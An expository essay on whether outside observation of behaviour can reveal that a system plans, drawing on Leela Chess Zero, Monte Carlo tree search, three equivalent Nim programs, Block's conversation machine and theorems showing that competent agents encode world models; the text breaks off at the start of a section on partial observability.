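# Can Behaviour Show That a System Plans? Black-Box Evidence for Tree Search and Counterfactual Reasoning

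## What it means to plan, and what an outside observer can see

To plan is to choose an action by working out where the available actions would lead. People plan when they pick a route through a city or a move in chess, and programmers have written planning into game-playing machines since the 1950s. But a good choice can also come from memory or from a learned rule that happens to work well, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which of these produced it.

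Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, can choose moves with or without searching ahead. It is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure gradually adjusts to improve the outputs. A forward pass is one run of the network, from an input at the first layer to an output at the last. Leela's network takes a chess position as input, and its output includes a probability for every legal move. The program could play from a single forward pass per turn by always choosing the most probable move, but it normally uses the network to guide a search through hundreds or thousands of possible continuations before moving.

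Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested the same Leela chess network with and without search. In their tournament, the network alone rated 2292 on the Elo scale used for chess players, and the network with 400 simulated continuations per move rated 2858. By the standard Elo formula, the searching version should score about 96 per cent of the points against the network alone. On single positions, however, the two often can't be distinguished by their moves. They were also tested on 10,000 puzzles, each counted as solved only if the program matched the entire solution move for move. The network alone solved 88.6 per cent and the searching version 99.6 per cent, so the two played exactly the same moves on at least 88 per cent of the puzzles.

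Enough games would separate the two ratings, but a rating does not identify a method either. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, a powerful chess engine that uses search. The network ran once for each legal move, did no explicit search, and solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles. DeepMind's program AlphaZero solved 95.6 per cent with 400 simulations per move. How far can behaviour alone show whether a system simulated the alternatives or had stored or learned the answers?

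### Function, algorithm and machine

Arguments about planning often confuse three descriptions of a system, which the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in his book *Vision* (1982). The first is the function the system computes, meaning which output goes with which input and what purpose that serves. The second is the algorithm, meaning the representations and steps that lead from input to output. The third is the physical process that carries out those steps, in silicon or in neurons. A patient person with enough paper could carry out Leela's search by hand, using the same algorithm on different machinery. Two systems can also compute the same function with different algorithms, and in principle one of them could be a giant table of stored answers. Planning is a property of the algorithm. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs sees a sample of the function and has to infer the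 rest, including the algorithm.

Neural networks complicate the question because search could happen in two places. The program around the network may search by calling the network repeatedly, or the network may have learned something like a search inside its layers. Ruoss and colleagues raise the second possibility for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They suggest that each layer could carry out one more step of an iterative computation, so deeper networks would have room for longer computations. When they varied depth and kept the number of parameters fixed, performance broadly improved up to about 16 layers and then levelled off. This result is consistent with a learned step-by-step computation, but also with the more ordinary benefits of depth. Showing that a system used only one forward pass, meaning a single run of the network, therefore does not by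 itself show that it did not search.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a good test case because its steps are explicit, so anyone with a program's code can check whether it runs MCTS. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes older chess programs as combining a search function, which simulates the look-ahead that many players do in their heads, with an evaluation function, which gives each board position a numeric score. Alan Turing proposed such a design in 1952, and IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Plaat, generations of researchers had learned to make the search try every move, because a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. MCTS, which Rémi Coulom named in 2006, instead samples moves and deliberately leaves some out.

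The algorithm grows a tree in the computer's memory. The root is the present position, each branch is a move, and each node is the position that a sequence of moves would produce. The tree grows through many repetitions, or simulations, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation into four steps:

1. Selection. The program starts at the root and walks down the existing tree, picking one branch at each node, until it reaches the edge.
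2. Expansion. It adds a new node there.
3. Evaluation. It estimates how good the new position is.
4. Backup. It carries the estimate back up the path to the root and updates the statistics of every branch along the way.

"Monte Carlo" refers to an older way of evaluating a new node, which the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) sets out. The program plays random moves from the node to the end of the game and uses the result as the score. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which replaces the random play-out with an estimate from its neural network.

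The search uses three numbers to choose which branch to follow down the tree. The prior is the probability that the network gives a move before any search. The value estimate is the average of all the evaluations returned through the move's branch, and the visit count is the number of simulations that have passed through it. Selection favours a high prior, a high value estimate and a low visit count. Early on, the search mostly follows the prior. Later, the value estimates matter more, but the visit count still sends some simulations down less-visited branches.

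*AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a relative of AlphaZero, gives simple rules for updating a branch's visit count, total value and mean value. Suppose three simulations have passed through a branch and their evaluations add up to 1.2, so the mean is 0.4. A fourth simulation returns 0.8. The count rises to 4, the total to 2.0 and the mean to 0.5. In the next simulation, the branch has a higher value than before and a slightly smaller exploration bonus.

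When the simulations run out, AlphaZero in match play takes the move with the most visits. It may seem odd not to take the move with the highest value, but a high average can rest on two or three lucky evaluations, whereas a branch collects many visits only if it keeps looking good as the evidence comes in. During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. Given a minute per move it could do far more, although it was still very selective by the standards of chess engines: Silver and colleagues report 80 thousand positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish. (A later account, DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, gives 60 thousand against roughly 60 million.)

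AlphaZero gets the consequences of each move from the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn to predict those consequences. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), each node of the tree corresponds to an internal state of a learned world model, which predicts what follows from each action in each state. The four steps carry over almost unchanged. A system can therefore search a tree of futures without containing anything that looks like a sequence of chessboards, so failing to find such a sequence doesn't rule out search.

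### What planning requires

Under a stricter definition, a system plans when it represents possible future courses of action, predicts and evaluates their outcomes, and chooses an action based on that evaluation. The choice must depend on the evaluation, in the sense that a sufficiently different evaluation would have produced a different choice. A program that runs an enormous search and then plays the move it would have played regardless of the result has not planned that move.

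A reflex involves none of this. When a puff of air makes an eye blink, no alternative to blinking is considered, so there is nothing to predict or evaluate.

Stored answers can produce perfect play without planning during the game. Stockfish can use an endgame tablebase, which Silver and colleagues describe as the product of exhaustive backward analysis. It gives the optimal move in every position with six pieces or fewer, and in some with seven. Building the table took an enormous amount of computation, but at the moment of play the program only looks up the entry. An observer would see faultless chess even though the program predicted no outcomes and compared no options.

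A system may consider only a single line of play, such as "I take, you take back, I give check". If that represented future affects the present move, the system has look-ahead, which is the use of represented future moves in choosing the present one. It is not searching, because search means comparing several futures. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinction in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They define a plan as a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, while a search algorithm considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. Inside a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they found a plan that drives the network's moves, but they could not find several plans present at once, or anything that would decide between them. Some people would call that planning, but the stricter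 usage separates the claim that a system looks ahead from the claim that it searches, and these need different evidence.

The borders are not always tidy. Ruoss and colleagues trained three types of network on Stockfish's verdicts and built a chess player from each:

- The move-naming player outputs Stockfish's preferred move directly.
- The move-scoring player gives every legal move a score and takes the highest.
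- The position-scoring player uses the rules of chess to work out the position after each legal move, scores those positions, and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.

They count all three players as searchless, which is reasonable by the standards of chess engines. But the position-scoring player does search one move deep, because it considers alternative moves, predicts the outcome of each, evaluates those outcomes and chooses accordingly. The move-scoring player doesn't predict outcomes, unless its network does so internally, and an outside observer can see none of these steps in the move-naming player.

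Their strength does not follow that order. In a comparison of small versions, the move-scoring player solved 83.3 per cent of the puzzles, the position-scoring player 77.5 per cent and the move-naming player 65.7 per cent. Much of the difference is probably because the move-scoring network had far more training examples. Still, anyone who used strength to judge how much each player plans would have wrongly ranked the move-scoring player first.

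### Two senses of counterfactual reasoning

Tree search is one form of counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would happen, or would have happened, under an action or condition other than the actual one. This definition covers two distinct questions, and a card game shows the difference between them better than chess does.

A poker player facing a last bet asks herself what would happen if she called. She cannot see her opponent's cards, so she averages over the hands he might hold and concludes that she would win three times in ten. She folds. Her opponent then turns over his cards and shows a bluff. Now she asks whether she would have won if she had called, and the answer is certainly yes. She imagines the same action both times, but in looking back she keeps her opponent's actual cards fixed and changes only her own decision.

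Tree search answers the forward-looking question for each branch. None of its four steps infers hidden circumstances from what actually happened and then replays events with one change. In chess, the forward-looking and backward-looking questions differ little, because both players see the whole board and the rules leave nothing to chance. Almost the only hidden circumstance is the opponent, as when we ask how a player who has just misplayed a rook ending would have handled a different ending. So even superb chess may give very little evidence for or against a system's ability to reason backwards from what happened.

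### What an observer may have to go on

How much anyone can conclude about a system depends on what they can get at. From least to most, an observer may have:

1. The outputs. The observer picks a position and sees a move, as often as patience allows. This is black-box access: control over inputs, sight of outputs, and nothing of the computation between them.
2. Output probabilities. Some systems also reveal how probable each possible output was. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, show a position in which White can give checkmate at once with a queen capture. Leela's network, without search, gave the mating move 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The chosen move alone would suggest that the network had missed the mate completely; the probabilities show that it came close to playing it.
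3. Time and cost. A plain forward pass takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic for an easy position as for a hard one, while a search can run for longer. Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's strength against its thinking time and found that it climbed. An outsider can measure delay or price without seeing any of the steps, though slow hardware produces delay too.
4. Visible reasoning text. Many language models write out intermediate steps before an answer, and the text may list options and reject some of them. It is still output. Whether it matches the computation that fixed the answer is a further question.
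5. Weights and activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next once training has ended. The activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes one particular input.
6. Source code and execution logs. The code shows which procedure the programmers wrote, and an execution log records the steps that the system took on a given occasion. For AlphaZero, the code would show at once that the program runs MCTS, and a log could show which branches it visited before a given move. Neither would explain what the network computes between its input and its output, because nobody wrote that part by hand.

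Weights and activations are the hardest of these items to interpret directly, because they are very long lists of numbers. One of researchers' two basic tools for interpreting them is the probe, a small model trained to extract specific information from a network's activations. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the activations at each grid square, which way a box would later move from that square. If a probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information is present in the activations, though the network may not use it.

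An internal intervention tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes chosen activations during a run, lets the computation continue, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Lin and colleagues do this in Leela's network by removing one component of the activations at a time and measuring how the probability of a move changes. The change has to be chosen with some care. When Taufeeque and colleagues shifted the Sokoban network's activations by a fixed amount in the direction their probe had found, the network began to choose actions at random, and they had to switch to the smallest change that moved the probe's reading past a threshold.

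Later work on the same network did not need the probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found groups of activations that each represent a box's future movement in a given direction. They edited these activations to make the network take a different action of their choosing, and succeeded in about 86 per cent of trials. This is strong evidence that the network's moves depend on a represented future. The success rate doesn't show whether the network also compares that future with others, since a system that represented only one plan would respond to the edit in the same way.

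## Different programs with the same behaviour

A short argument seems to show that behaviour can never reveal whether a system plans:

1. Different algorithms can compute the same function, and some of them plan while others don't.
2. An observer with black-box access learns at most which function the system computes.
3. So no amount of observation can tell the observer which of these algorithms the system runs.

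The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute a premise or ask a different question. It is also a claim about what outputs can prove. If two programs would produce the same outputs, seeing those outputs doesn't change the odds between them, but an observer may already have good reasons to think one is much more likely.

### Three programs for Nim

The game of Nim gives a small, complete example of the first premise. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last match wins. With three heaps of at most five matches each, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 positions, including the empty board.

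One way to play perfectly is to search the full game tree. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the program tries each of the twelve legal moves, then every reply, and so on until the board is empty. It then works backwards, marking a move as winning if it leaves the opponent without a winning move. The game can continue in 431,128 different ways from this position, and a search that doesn't store earlier results goes through all of them. It finds only one winning move, taking two matches from the heap of three.

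A second program uses the exclusive-or rule. It writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the 1s in each column:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The rule is to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Here only the twos column is odd, and reducing the heap of three to one makes it even, so the program also takes two matches from that heap. The rule works because any move from an all-even position makes some column odd, and a player who faces an odd column can always make every column even again. The empty board is all even, so the player who keeps doing this takes the last match.

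The third program looks up each move in a table with 216 entries, one for each position. The entry for 3, 4, 5 is "two from the heap of three".

The player to move can force a win from 188 of the 216 positions, sometimes in several ways. From 1, 1, 1, for example, taking any one of the matches wins. In 27 other positions every move loses, and on the empty board there is no move. Suppose all three programs break ties between equally good moves by taking from the smallest heap, or the leftmost if two are equal, and by taking as few matches as possible. They then give the same move in every position, though only the search program considers alternatives.

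Other equivalent programs fall between these. For example, a programmer could write the exclusive-or rule so that it tries each of the twelve moves and checks whether the columns come out even. That program searches one move deep, like the chess player in Ruoss and colleagues' study, which scores the position after each legal move. It also makes the same choices at Nim.

### What no finite set of experiments can exclude

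Suppose an observer tests a program on 50 Nim positions and sees perfect play each time. The program might store the right answers for those 50 and play at random everywhere else, and testing more positions could reveal this. If the observer instead tests every position and sees perfect play, the program could still be using the search, the rule or the table, and no positions are left that could distinguish them.

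Even testing every position establishes how a program behaves only if it always responds to a given position the same way. A program with a memory could play perfectly for a thousand games and then blunder. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied such machines, limiting them to a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to its next state, and the state determines the output. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but never the states. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in another.

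An experimenter presses a button on a box a thousand times, and the box's lamp stays dark. The box may never light the lamp, or it may count presses and light it on the 1,001st. If the experimenter knows that the box has at most ten states, ten dark readings, one before the first press and one after each of nine presses, are enough to show that the lamp will never light. If the readings came from ten different states, the lamp is dark in every state. If a state came up twice, the box is in a loop of dark states, because the button is its only input.

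Moore proved that if the experimenter knows a bound on the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can establish how the machine will respond to every future sequence of inputs. Without the second condition, an early input might permanently shut off part of the machine. The experiment can be enormously long because the number of candidate machines grows extremely fast with the number of states, so the result is more useful as a statement of principle than as a way to test a computer.

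Knowing a bound on the number of states solves the problem of having too few tests, but it doesn't help distinguish equivalent machines. The dark box may have one dark state or ten, and no sequence of button presses will show which. Similarly, someone who knew a bound on a Nim program's memory could become certain through testing that it will never blunder, but still not know whether it searches.

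### Block's conversation machine

The best-known philosophical version of the argument, in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is about intelligence. Block attacks the view that being intelligent means being able to respond sensibly in conversation, whatever the other party says. The view derives from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block's version of the view covers the replies the machine would have given to other messages as well as those it does give. Nobody can then object that the view relies on too few tests, so his counterexample has to be a machine that would respond sensibly to anything said to it.

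Block imagines a very large team of programmers going through all the strings of sentences that people could type in an hour, which are finite in number. The programmers pick out the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sense, and store them in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, and it continues in the same way. The machine can keep up a sensible conversation for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

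Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, and he calls it a tree-searcher. The name could mislead here, because the machine only finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply stored there. It doesn't compare or evaluate possible futures. Storing a tree in memory, as MCTS also does, is therefore not enough for planning.

A critic can say that Block has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning. Block replies with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones has White in one game and Black in the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Once we learn this, we stop treating his moves as evidence of his own intelligence. The story works even better for planning, because a grandmaster, not Jones, looked ahead before each of those moves.

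Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, and not its inner processes as Block claims, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this is right about conversation, it does not help with Nim, where the three programs make the same moves. Planning depends on inner processing by definition, whether or not intelligence does.

### What limits on size and speed exclude

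Block's machine could not be built. He starts from an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, the machine would have to store 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A lookup table for chess would be smaller but still infeasible. Estimates put the number of legal positions at around 10^44, so a table with 10^24 entries would cover about one position in 10^20.

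Block replies that he needs only a logically possible machine, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is fair, but it doesn't help someone who has an actual machine and wants to know what is inside it. Physical limits give that person evidence besides inputs and outputs, which weakens the second premise.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how much a limit on size can exclude. A program counts as a lookup table if it stores some representation of each input and each output and finds its answer by searching through them. Compression is allowed, provided the entries remain separate. If an observer has tested N inputs, the table has 2N entries, and a standard result on codes gives its minimum length. When all the entries differ, it is

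2N × log₂(2N) bits.

For 1,000 tests this comes to about 21,900 bits. A program that passes all 1,000 tests and is shorter than that is not a lookup table. But the observer needs to know the program's length, which cannot be learned from inputs and outputs.

The result rules out tables that store every tested case separately, but not programs that do some computation and then use a smaller table. In Nim, the choice of which heap sizes to reduce doesn't depend on the order of the heaps, so a program can sort them first and store 56 entries instead of 216. It then applies the stored move to the leftmost heap of the right size. Because sorting discards the original order, this program is no longer just a table in the sense above. It computes part of the answer and looks up the rest, but it still never considers an alternative move.

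Compact rules survive because their length doesn't grow with the number of cases. Imagine Nim with three heaps of up to a trillion matches, which has about 10^36 positions:

| Program | Size | Work for one move |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | A few lines | Up to 10^36 positions, even if it never examines one twice |
| Exclusive-or rule | A few lines | 40 binary columns |
| Table | 10^36 entries | One look-up |

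If a program plays this game perfectly but is too small to hold the table and answers too quickly to have done the full search, the exclusive-or rule is the only one of the three that it could be running. The physical limits are therefore evidence against planning here. Showing that a system couldn't have stored all the answers doesn't show that it is searching.

Unlike Nim, chess has no known short, exact rule. This makes search more plausible in a strong chess program, but an approximate rule may be good enough, and a network trained to copy a search may contain such a rule. The size argument rules out the giant table, but not search or an approximate rule.

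A quick answer can rule out a method that would have taken too long, but a slow answer rules out very little, because a programmer can add a delay to a rule-based program. Even a quick answer rules out only a search during play, since the program may be looking up stored results, as Stockfish can with an endgame tablebase.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* takes a related approach that does not require knowing a program's length. It models policies as finite-state machines and examines how their performance grows as the environment gets bigger. A table eventually runs out of entries, so its performance stops growing. The post proves that policies whose performance grows faster than a certain bound must share a structural feature. This is progress on separating structure from storage, but the structure need not involve search. At Nim, a machine with two states can determine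 whether the player to move is winning, for heaps of any size. It reads the heap sizes in binary, one column at a time, and stores only whether any column so far had an odd number of 1s.

Some people would rather build the physical limit into the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that averts an exponential explosion in the resources required. Block reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett put this objection to him in 1978. He accepts the amended definition and replies that it gives him what he wanted, a condition on internal processing. He also finds "averts" ambiguous. A trimmed version of his machine might qualify if the word means postponing the explosion for long enough, and human beings might not qualify if it means avoiding the explosion altogether. Nim with very large heaps shows that the amendment is not a test of planning. The full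 search and the table both fail its strictest version, because the search needs too much time and the table too much storage, while the exclusive-or rule passes without examining any alternative moves.

### Whether the search happened earlier

Some process has to produce a giant table. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He tentatively defined an agent-like architecture as one that has a world model and a goal, and searches over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. AlphaZero's tree search fits this description well.

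Garrabrant did not regard the giant table as a direct counterexample, because using an agent-like architecture may be the only way to find such a table. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention. The last option covers a machine that prints every possible table, because someone still has to pick out the good one. Garrabrant mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that makes the conjecture both true and useful.

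The Nim table supports part of this answer. If someone filled it with random legal moves, the chance of getting all the entries right, with ties broken as above, would be less than one in 10^179. So whatever produced the table almost certainly used information about the game. But a programmer could have produced the same entries by running the full search or by applying the exclusive-or rule, and an observer can't tell from the entries which method was used.

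One can always look further back in a program's history. If the programmer used the rule, somebody had to discover it, and that person presumably thought ahead at some point. In the discussion of Garrabrant's question, someone suggested treating evolution as the search behind a wasp's fixed routine. Including history this remote makes the conjecture much easier to defend, but less informative about what happens when the program chooses a move. Block makes the related point that his own machine's processing would be just as elementary if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it.

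Later work has tried to make the conjecture precise. *Agent structure problem*, a short guide to the question, calls it "pre-formal" and says that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair hopes to turn the informal reasoning into counting arguments, which would compare how many well-behaved programs have the structure with how many lack it. A probabilistic claim fits the Nim case better than strict implication would, since the rule and the table are already counterexamples to strict implication if we look only at the program itself. A probabilistic result would still depend on which programs we count and how much weight we give to each. For instance, a preference for short programs would penalise the Nim table, but it would not favour the search over the rule.

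### Predicting a system as if it were rational

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we can look at an alarm clock and, without opening it, predict when it will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

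Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He is writing about belief and desire, but the same account can be given of agency, on which being an agent is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. One of his examples is a chess computer. From the intentional stance, we predict that it won't take your knight because it knows of a line of play in which it would then lose a rook. He also applies the stance to thermostats and even to lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground.

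For Nim, we might assume that a program wants the last match and understands the game. We would then predict that from 3, 4, 5 it takes two from the heap of three, and we would be right about the search, the rule and the table. In the 27 positions where every move loses, the intentional stance doesn't predict a particular move, so we need the design stance and the tie-breaking rule. This is equally true of all three programs, so if predictability makes one of them an agent, the other two are agents as well.

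This is a consistent way to use the word "agent", and behaviour can settle whether a system is an agent in this sense, but not whether it plans. We can predict the table's moves well by assuming that it wants to win. But the table never considers a move, such as taking a match from the heap of four, and rejects it, and Dennett's account doesn't require it to.

His demand for a large volume of successful predictions has some force, because meeting it requires testing a system more widely. The 216-entry table, for example, fails on a heap of six. Or suppose the players can agree before a game that whoever takes the last match loses. The search program needs only a different score for the empty board, while the original rule and table would lose games they could have won. Success across many goals is stronger evidence than success at one, and in some settings it even lets an observer extract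 a world model from a policy. But different programs can also behave identically in the enlarged game. A table with 432 entries covers both versions, and the exclusive-or rule needs one extra clause: if a move would leave only single matches, leave an odd number of them.

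## What competent behaviour does prove: theorems on world models

Perfect play at one game may come from a rule that fits only that game. Success at many different goals in the same environment is more informative, because the right choices depend on how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent enough at goals that take several steps, an observer can work out those probabilities from its choices alone. This is probably the strongest positive result for black-box inference in this area. It requires no access to weights or activations and no assumptions about the agent's design or training. But it shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with one.

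### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of moving to each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and these probabilities don't change over time. The agent always sees which state it is in, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other.

A robot in a small building might face a sticky door between the kitchen and the hall. When it pushes the door from the kitchen, it reaches the hall with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays in the kitchen. In the theorem, a world model is a list of estimates of such probabilities, one for every combination of state, action and next state.

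A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually and push the door, then be in the hall at the next step". The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal may also consist of several sequences joined by "or", and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

The theorem defines competence relative to the best possible agent. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best agent's chance. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

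### How choices reveal probabilities

To find out how often the door opens, the observer makes the robot bet on it:

1. The observer chooses a number of trials, say 25, and a threshold k.
2. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. If its first action is to turn left, it must then push the door 25 times and get through at most k times. If its first action is to turn right, it must get through more than k times.
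3. The observer records the first action. There is no need to watch the rest.
4. The observer repeats this with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the first threshold at which the robot turns left.
5. That threshold divided by 25 is the estimate of the door's probability.

The first action matters so much because nothing the robot does later can improve its odds. It has to keep returning to the kitchen and pushing, and the door does the rest. So a competent robot picks whichever alternative is likelier:

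| Threshold k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 79% |
| 11 | 35% | 65% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 13 | 65% | 35% |
| 14 | 79% | 21% |

A perfect robot first turns left at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. A robot with δ = 0.5 may take the worse alternative, provided it is at least half as likely as the better one. It could first turn left anywhere from 11 to 14, so the estimate lies between 0.44 and 0.56.

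Each trial uses two sub-goals and the opening signal adds one, so 25 trials make a goal of depth 51. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, Theorem 1 guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the fraction is 0.5/50 = 0.01, and the error is at most 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.5/25 = 0.02, and the error is at most about 0.14. The error in the door example is smaller than these bounds because the proof uses a general inequality that is loose in most cases.

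Even a very poor agent's behaviour can be informative if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.99, an agent need only succeed a hundredth as often as the best one, yet the formula still gives an error of at most 0.1 at depth 5,001. But rare events can go undetected. If the door opened one time in a hundred, the chance of no successes in 25 trials would be 78 per cent, so a perfect robot would turn left at every threshold, just as it would if the door never opened.

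### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each bet is a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the door opens with probability 0.2, and the robot must choose between getting through once and failing several times in a row. The probability of seven failures in a row is 0.21, and of eight is 0.17, so the robot chooses failure when the run is seven long and switches to getting through once when it is eight. An observer who sees the switch there can conclude that the door opens with a probability between 0.188 and 0.204.

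The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. All of them broke the theorem's assumptions, because at every depth tested they failed completely at some goals. This meant that δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked fairly well on average. With goals of depth 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced.

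For the most experienced agents, deeper goals reduced the error from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, but going up to depth 600 reduced it no further. These agents had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and estimating the probabilities from 100 tries gives an error of roughly 0.03. The remaining error probably comes from what the agents hadn't learned, which more questioning could not recover.

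These agents were model-based, though. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to decide its bets. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment fairly tests whether an observer can recover a model that is known to be there. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one, and the only support for that claim is the proof.

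Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, partly explains why the broken assumptions mattered so little. He proves a version of the theorem in which the agent's failures need only be small on average over the bets, and the agent may choose at random. This version adds a term to the error bound that is proportional to the average failure rate and does not shrink as goals get deeper.

These bounds are also difficult to apply in practice, because the failure rate compares an agent with the best possible agent, whose chance of success depends on the probabilities the observer wants to recover. Richens and colleagues could calculate the failure rate because they had built the environment. An observer in an unfamiliar environment would need some other reason to think the agent is competent.

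### Immediate goals and good regulators

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. When the agent has to reach its goal on the very next step, a better proof wouldn't help. Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that no procedure can extract any bound on the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent with only such goals, even an optimal one. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. Suppose that pushing and pulling the sticky door work equally well. A robot that always pushes is then making the best choice for reaching the hall on the next step, whether the door opens one time in a hundred or ninety-nine times in a hundred. Such an agent may still contain a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

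An older and more famous result, the good regulator theorem published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, has the same problem. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must, under several strong assumptions, have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as a model, with the action for each state standing for the state. But the policy may assign the same action to every state. A heater that always runs on low would qualify in a room where low is always right, and nobody could learn anything about the room from it. Nayebi connects this with depth, since constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail once success requires coordinating several steps.

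### Beliefs that merely fit the behaviour

Representation theorems also derive probabilities from choices, but they assume that the agent's choices are consistent rather than, as Richens and colleagues do, that the agent succeeds at its tasks. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the person behaves as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, for example, could reasonably choose at random whatever it believed. So the beliefs assigned to an agent in this way need not reflect anything it has learned about its environment.

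The sticky door shows why the theorem has to assume that the robot is competent. Suppose the robot acts as if the door opened 80 per cent of the time, when it actually opens 50 per cent of the time. The robot would first turn left at a threshold of 20, and the observer would calculate a probability of 0.8. But at a threshold of 18 the robot would turn right, committing itself to at least 19 successful openings, and it would meet that goal less than 1 per cent of the time. This failure rate is far too high for the theorem to give a useful bound.

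Richens and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent only has to do well as judged by its own world model. The proof still works, and the procedure returns the agent's own model, even if that model is inaccurate. This variant is closer to Savage's result, with weaker demands on the agent's rationality, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

Failure to extract a world model from an agent's behaviour is weak evidence that the agent lacks one. An agent could have an accurate model but plan badly, and its poor bets would then hide what it had learned. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that probing the agent's activations might recover the model in such a case.

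### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

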